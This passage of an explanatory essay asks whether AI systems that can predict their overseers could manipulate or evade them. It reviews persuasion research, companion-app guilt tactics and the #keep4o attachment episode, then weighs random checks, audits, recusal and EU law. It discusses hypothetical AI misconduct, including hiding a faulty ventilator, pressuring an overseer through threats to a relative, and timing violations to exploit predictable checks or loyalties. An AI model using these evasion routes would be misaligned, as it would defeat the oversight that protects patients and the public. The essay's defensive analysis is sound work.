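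An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of getting people to agree with it more when it had personal information about them, and 21.3% higher odds when it didn't. If a human opponent's chance were 50%, GPT-4's would be about 65% with the information and 55% without it. But the study had only 150 debates per condition, so the gap between the two figures is very uncertain.

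Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that personality and moral values would be more useful for tailoring messages than the demographic facts researchers usually supply. None of these experiments gave a model information about whom someone loves or feels loyal to, and that information might have a larger effect.

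Even so, a system that can't predict individuals can easily send everyone the same generic message and lose little effectiveness, since messages tailored to the wrong kind of person do worse than generic ones.

### Attachment to AI systems

People can also become attached to the AI system itself, and then their loyalty may work directly against oversight. Some companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, encourage attachment and discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbye messages to six such apps, each after four exchanges in a new conversation. Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation, such as "You're leaving already?", 37% of the time on average, while the sixth, a wellness app, never did.

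In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 messages after their goodbye. The average was 3.60 when the companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 0.93 when it said it existed solely for them. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

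The researchers used these stock lines on everyone, so the lines worked without any prediction of the individual. The study is weaker evidence about loyalty, because 15 minutes is too short to form a deep bond. The researchers expected guilt to matter more in established relationships.

The protests over GPT-4o involved longer relationships. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash from users was severe enough that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Protests continued under the hashtag #keep4o when OpenAI announced that it would end outside developers' access to the model in February 2026.

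*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of personal attachment to the model in 402 of them (27%). One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar reactions in Japanese and English, including one from a person who compared the change to losing a companion.

Withdrawing a model is one of the most basic ways for people to stop an AI system, and users' attachment to GPT-4o helped to delay its withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional sensitivity can lead its users to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o could have had this effect without planning it or forecasting anyone's behaviour, simply because many people liked talking to it.

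The episode also has more ordinary explanations. Most of the posts showed no personal attachment, and many complained about disrupted work or the loss of a choice they had paid for. OpenAI may have restored the model simply to keep its customers. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, and they weren't responsible for overseeing the model.

Professional overseers may still be at some risk, because closeness can grow just from regular contact. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions of the AI used personal information or remembered earlier conversations, and one did neither. Changes in how close people felt to the AI came more from repeated use than from personalisation. An overseer who works with the same system every day has far more contact with it than these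 participants had. But discussing one's relationships is more intimate than checking software, and people who feel close to an assistant may still be willing to switch it off. Researchers could test this by comparing how readily people shut down an AI system they have worked with for months and an equally faulty one that is new to them.

### Records that later models can use

Errors by today's models don't protect people permanently, because companies may keep the information that people reveal now. Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media, writes in *AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026) that models can draw on hundreds of a person's past chatbot conversations, including requests for relationship advice. A better model could reanalyze the same records and extract information that an earlier one missed. If Anna asked a chatbot in 2026 how to help her brother hide a debt,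 a model released in 2030 could use that conversation to predict how far she would go for him.

*MERIT* (2026) describes an AI system for selling insurance that uses records of past conversations to guide later attempts at persuasion. It keeps a summary of each year's conversation with a customer, including how it ended and what concessions were made. The customers were simulated, so the study doesn't show that the method works on real people.

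Velez and colleagues ran a similar test with real users. They took each person's conversations from the four weeks before the experiment, ran them through the model again with the instruction to argue about basic income, and counted how often it would have raised the subject. The third of users with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. The old conversations therefore helped to predict what people would talk about, but not who would change their mind, since users with higher counts were no more persuaded.

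Records also go out of date. Anna may have fallen out with her brother by 2030, and her old messages might then lead a model to overestimate her loyalty to him. But a company that held her newer messages could correct for this, and Anna has no reliable way to take back the old ones.

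## What keeps oversight working when the overseers can be predicted?

A safeguard that relies on an AI system failing to predict its overseers will weaken as models improve and gain access to more personal records. Other safeguards, mainly random checks and overseers who fail independently of one another, could work even against a system that could predict its overseers exactly. In some cases an overseer is safer *because* the system can predict her. Most of the evidence comes from people and governments rather than AI systems.

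### Keeping only the key secret

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published principles for military ciphers, the best known of which is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change its key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a method that thousands of soldiers have learned. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) calls the use of published methods a basic rule of cryptography. *Security Through Obscurity*, an article from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, calls a cipher with a secret method "brittle" because little protection remains once someone discovers the method.

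Anna can't replace her bond with her brother once a model has information about it, so the bond is more like a cipher's method than its key. An organisation that applied Kerckhoffs's principle to oversight would assume that the AI system has information about its overseers' friendships, habits and written rules. The organisation would keep secret only things it can change at will, such as a random number.

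Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to human oversight, because human judgement doesn't divide neatly into a method and a key. A good cipher stays secure when its method is known, as long as the key is secret, but someone who knows a reviewer's habits can get more bad work past her. Randomness can't hide those habits, because she uses them to judge. Under the principle, an AI system's ignorance of people can still be a useful extra obstacle, but oversight shouldn't depend on it.

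### Random checks

Game theorists study checks with the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who has a reason to break a rule. Suppose the violator gains *g* if nobody checks and loses *p* if someone does. If the chance of a check is *q*, the expected gain from a violation is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qp*

which is negative when *q* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *p*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, checks deter when their probability is above 10%. *Timely inspection and deterrence* states the general condition: a violator must expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

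Overseers can publish how often they check an AI system's jobs, but they must keep secret which jobs they will check. A system that learns the rate is 11% learns only that breaking the rules isn't worth the risk. If overseers check every tenth job, a system that detects the pattern can safely break the rules in the other nine.

Choosing by instinct has a similar weakness. Suppose half of the jobs look unusual and half look routine, and an overseer checks 20% of the unusual ones and 2% of the routine ones. She checks 11% of jobs overall, but a system that has learned her habits will break the rules in routine jobs. She can still check unusual jobs more often, as long as she checks each type at a rate above its threshold and uses a random number generator to pick which jobs of that type to check.

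A fixed number of checks also helps a system predict when it will be inspected. If an inspector has ten checks for 100 jobs and the system can count them, it can predict that no more will follow the tenth. The inspector can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each job, whether to check it. Making the random draw after the job is finished is better still, because even a system that predicts human behaviour perfectly can't discover a random number that doesn't exist yet. The inspector can then check records that the system can't alter.

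In the earlier hospital example, the system gained 1 unit if it hid a fault successfully and lost 4 if someone revealed it, so the threshold is a 20% chance of exposure. If the hospital tests more than a fifth of its machines at random, and the tests always reveal faults, hiding one brings the system an expected loss even if it correctly predicts that Sara will keep quiet.

If a check works only when the checker finds the violation and reports it, the quality of the checker matters too. Call the chance of this *r*. Checks then deter when

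*qr* > *g* / (*g* + *p*)

If *r* is 50%, the hospital must check more than 40% of its machines to deter the system. When reporting the fault would expose Sara's best friend, *r* is only 15%, so even having her check every machine would not be enough. Choosing machines at random can't make up for a checker who will predictably stay silent.

For the checks to work, the system must also predict that they will continue. If checks deter every violation, they find nothing, and a manager may be tempted to save money by dropping them. A system that predicts this can wait until the checks stop. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can instead announce a strategy in advance and commit to it. The hospital could do this by adopting a rule that its managers cannot waive.

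Finally, a check may come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation if the inspection is still to serve its purpose. The prospect of a check next month might deter a system from hiding a faulty ventilator, but if the system hides it anyway, that check won't help a patient who needs the ventilator tonight.

### Evidence from random audits

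Brazil's federal government has used random checks on a large scale since 2003, when it began auditing municipalities chosen in public lotteries held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. After each draw, 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each selected municipality. The draws could be public because the auditors examined how mayors had already spent federal money over the previous three or four years.

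Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with ones that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. Both groups had the same chance of selection, so this figure measures the effect of having been audited, not of the whole programme. They think mayors who had been audited came to see another audit as more likely. In places with local media, an additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, which supports this explanation.

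Avis and colleagues also cite two experiments that changed the risk of being audited. In 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, 24% of the reported spending on village projects was missing. When villages knew that an audit was certain, that figure fell by 8 percentage points.

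The Indonesian result is a reason not to rely on the simple formula, because about 16% of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Perhaps the auditors missed some of the theft, or officials expected little punishment. The Brazilian evidence suggests that punishment matters a great deal. Past audits raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%, and in the researchers' model, legal consequences explain 72% of the fall in corruption.

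Publishing more information about audits may have little effect. When Avis and colleagues simulated telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits, corruption changed only modestly, because some mayors learned that they had overestimated the risk. Similarly, if an AI developer announces its checking rate, a system that had overestimated that rate could misbehave more.

The audits also had no detectable effect on mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. This makes sense because a penalty can deter a deliberate choice but not an honest mistake. Random checks on AI systems might deter deliberate concealment but catch ordinary errors only after they happen.

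### When it helps to be predictable

Sometimes people protect themselves by making their response known in advance. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person can gain in a negotiation by giving up the freedom to back down. For example, kidnappers have less reason to seize a company's staff if they know the company has made itself unable to pay ransoms.

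Two other economists applied the idea to emotions, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose Sara would lose 3 units of pay by reporting a small fault and 2 by ignoring it. If she cares only about her own losses, she will ignore it, and a system that predicts this will hide the fault. But if deception makes her angry enough to report it anyway, a system that predicts this has no reason to hide the fault, and she loses nothing. Acting on her anger would cost her more than ignoring the fault, but she rarely has to act on it because she is known for doing so.

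Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace this theory from game theory to recent psychological experiments. In one of these, *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, participants decided how much money to offer another player after seeing a written threat from that player and a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the player demanded 70% of the money, a less believable threat, participants offered more if the face was angry. When the player demanded an even split, the expression made no difference. Anger therefore seems to make doubtful threats more believable, at least to people dividing money with a stranger. It is unknown whether an AI system would respond the same way.

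An accurate forecast of Sara's anger would protect oversight, just as knowing that an overseer refuses bribes would. If the system wrongly predicted that she would respond hyper-rationally, it would be more likely to try to get around her.

An organisation can get much the same result without relying on anyone's temper. It could ban overseers from trading an approval for anything an AI system offers, require them to report every offer, and make approvals valid only with a second signature. A system that took these rules into account would have little reason to bargain with one overseer, however much she wanted what it offered.

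But a known commitment can also be a weakness. If overseers always switch off a system when an alarm sounds about it, another system could raise a false alarm about the program that monitors it and get that program switched off. Loyalty can also commit someone to giving in, as when Sara obeys because her mother is threatened. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analyses predict none. The theory could apply to threats against overseers as much as to threats they make.

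### Overseers who fail together

An organisation can also ask several people to check the same work. If three overseers each miss or ignore 10% of violations, and their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1% of violations (10% × 10% × 10%).

A shared loyalty changes this completely. Suppose that in 5% of cases the violation would expose a friend of all three, and all three keep quiet. In the other 95%, each fails independently about 5.3% of the time, so each still fails in 10% of cases overall:

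0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10

The chance that all three fail is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.050

or about 5%, which is 50 times as high as before. Seven more overseers with the same friend would hardly reduce it. And a system that knew about the friendship could save its violations for exactly those cases, in which all three overseers always fail.

Even the 0.1% figure assumes that the system can't choose when to act. Over 1,000 jobs, three independent overseers would fail together about once, and a system that could predict that failure would wait for it. An organisation can prevent this by choosing the overseers at random after each job. If a pool of 30 people includes three friends of the person at fault, the chance of drawing all three is 1 in 4,060, compared with 1 in 10 for a pool of five.

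Courts and auditors have long had rules for keeping personal ties out of judgements. One is recusal, where someone withdraws from a case because of a personal connection to it, as judges do when a close relative is involved. People say they are less willing to report a close friend than a stranger, so replacing the culprit's friend with an overseer who doesn't know the culprit should make a report more likely. Recusal works only if the organisation knows about the friendship, so overseers would have to declare their ties.

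Rotating overseers limits how long they have to form attachments. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must hand over the role after five years. But a new auditor knows less about the company, and researchers disagree about whether mandatory rotation improves audits. Rotating the people who oversee an AI system could also limit their attachment to the system itself.

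Better evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment contributed.

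According to Avis and colleagues, Brazil's audit programme also prevents auditors from choosing which projects to examine, and working in teams gives each auditor less opportunity for corruption. Neither study tested friendship directly. The Gujarat auditors had a financial incentive to please the factories, and such an incentive is easier to remove than affection for a colleague.

### What European law requires

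The European Union's AI Act includes rules on both human oversight and manipulation. The current oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

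The article comes closest to requiring independent overseers in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only 1%. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't require random checks, rotation or recusal, and two close friends could satisfy the two-person rule.

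Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the ban on manipulation in place:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

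Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all these conditions must be met, but that the company need not have intended the manipulation.

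Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and love for a relative isn't on the list. If an AI system used Sara's fear for her mother to keep her quiet, Article 5 would probably prohibit this only if it met the conditions of the broader ban on manipulation. An honest and open appeal to her feelings would probably be legal.

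The ban has had little visible effect so far. In an earlier article in the same series, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the prohibitions began only on 2 August 2026. The Act also penalises companies, not AI systems. The penalties give companies a reason to prevent manipulation, but they would deter an AI system from manipulating an overseer only if the system's goals included protecting the company.

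### Cost, penalties and judgement

Even short checks add up when an AI system does a lot of work. If a system completes a million jobs and each check takes ten minutes, checking 11% of them takes more than 18,000 hours. Heavier penalties would allow fewer checks. If the system gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 99 when caught, the threshold for deterring violations falls from 10% to 1%. But if the gain is 81 and the loss is 9, the threshold rises to 90%. When one successful violation could do irreversible damage or put the system beyond human control, people need to approve each such action in advance.

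The formula also assumes that the violator cares about the penalty. Brazilian mayors can lose their freedom or reputation, while an AI system might face shutdown, retraining or less access to tools. If none of these affects anything the system is trying to achieve, *p* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no rate of checking deters it. Random checks could still expose such a system. If each violation has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the system has about a 0.5% chance of committing 50 violations undetected. But it has a 90% chance of getting away with a single violation, so random checks help mainly against repeated small violations.

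The hardest problem is that an organisation can't randomise judgement. It can draw lots to decide which design to review and who reviews it, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the design is safe. Choosing reviewers at random helps only if they have different weaknesses. If they all trained in the same way and overlook the same kind of flaw, a system that knows this can get a bad design past any of them.

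Organisations can rely less on judgement when they have something to measure. An engineer who tests a ventilator with her own instruments doesn't have to decide whether to trust the system's report. Measurement is harder when the question is whether a care plan respects a patient's wishes or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Reviewers then have to weigh reasons and evidence, some of which may come from the system they are judging.
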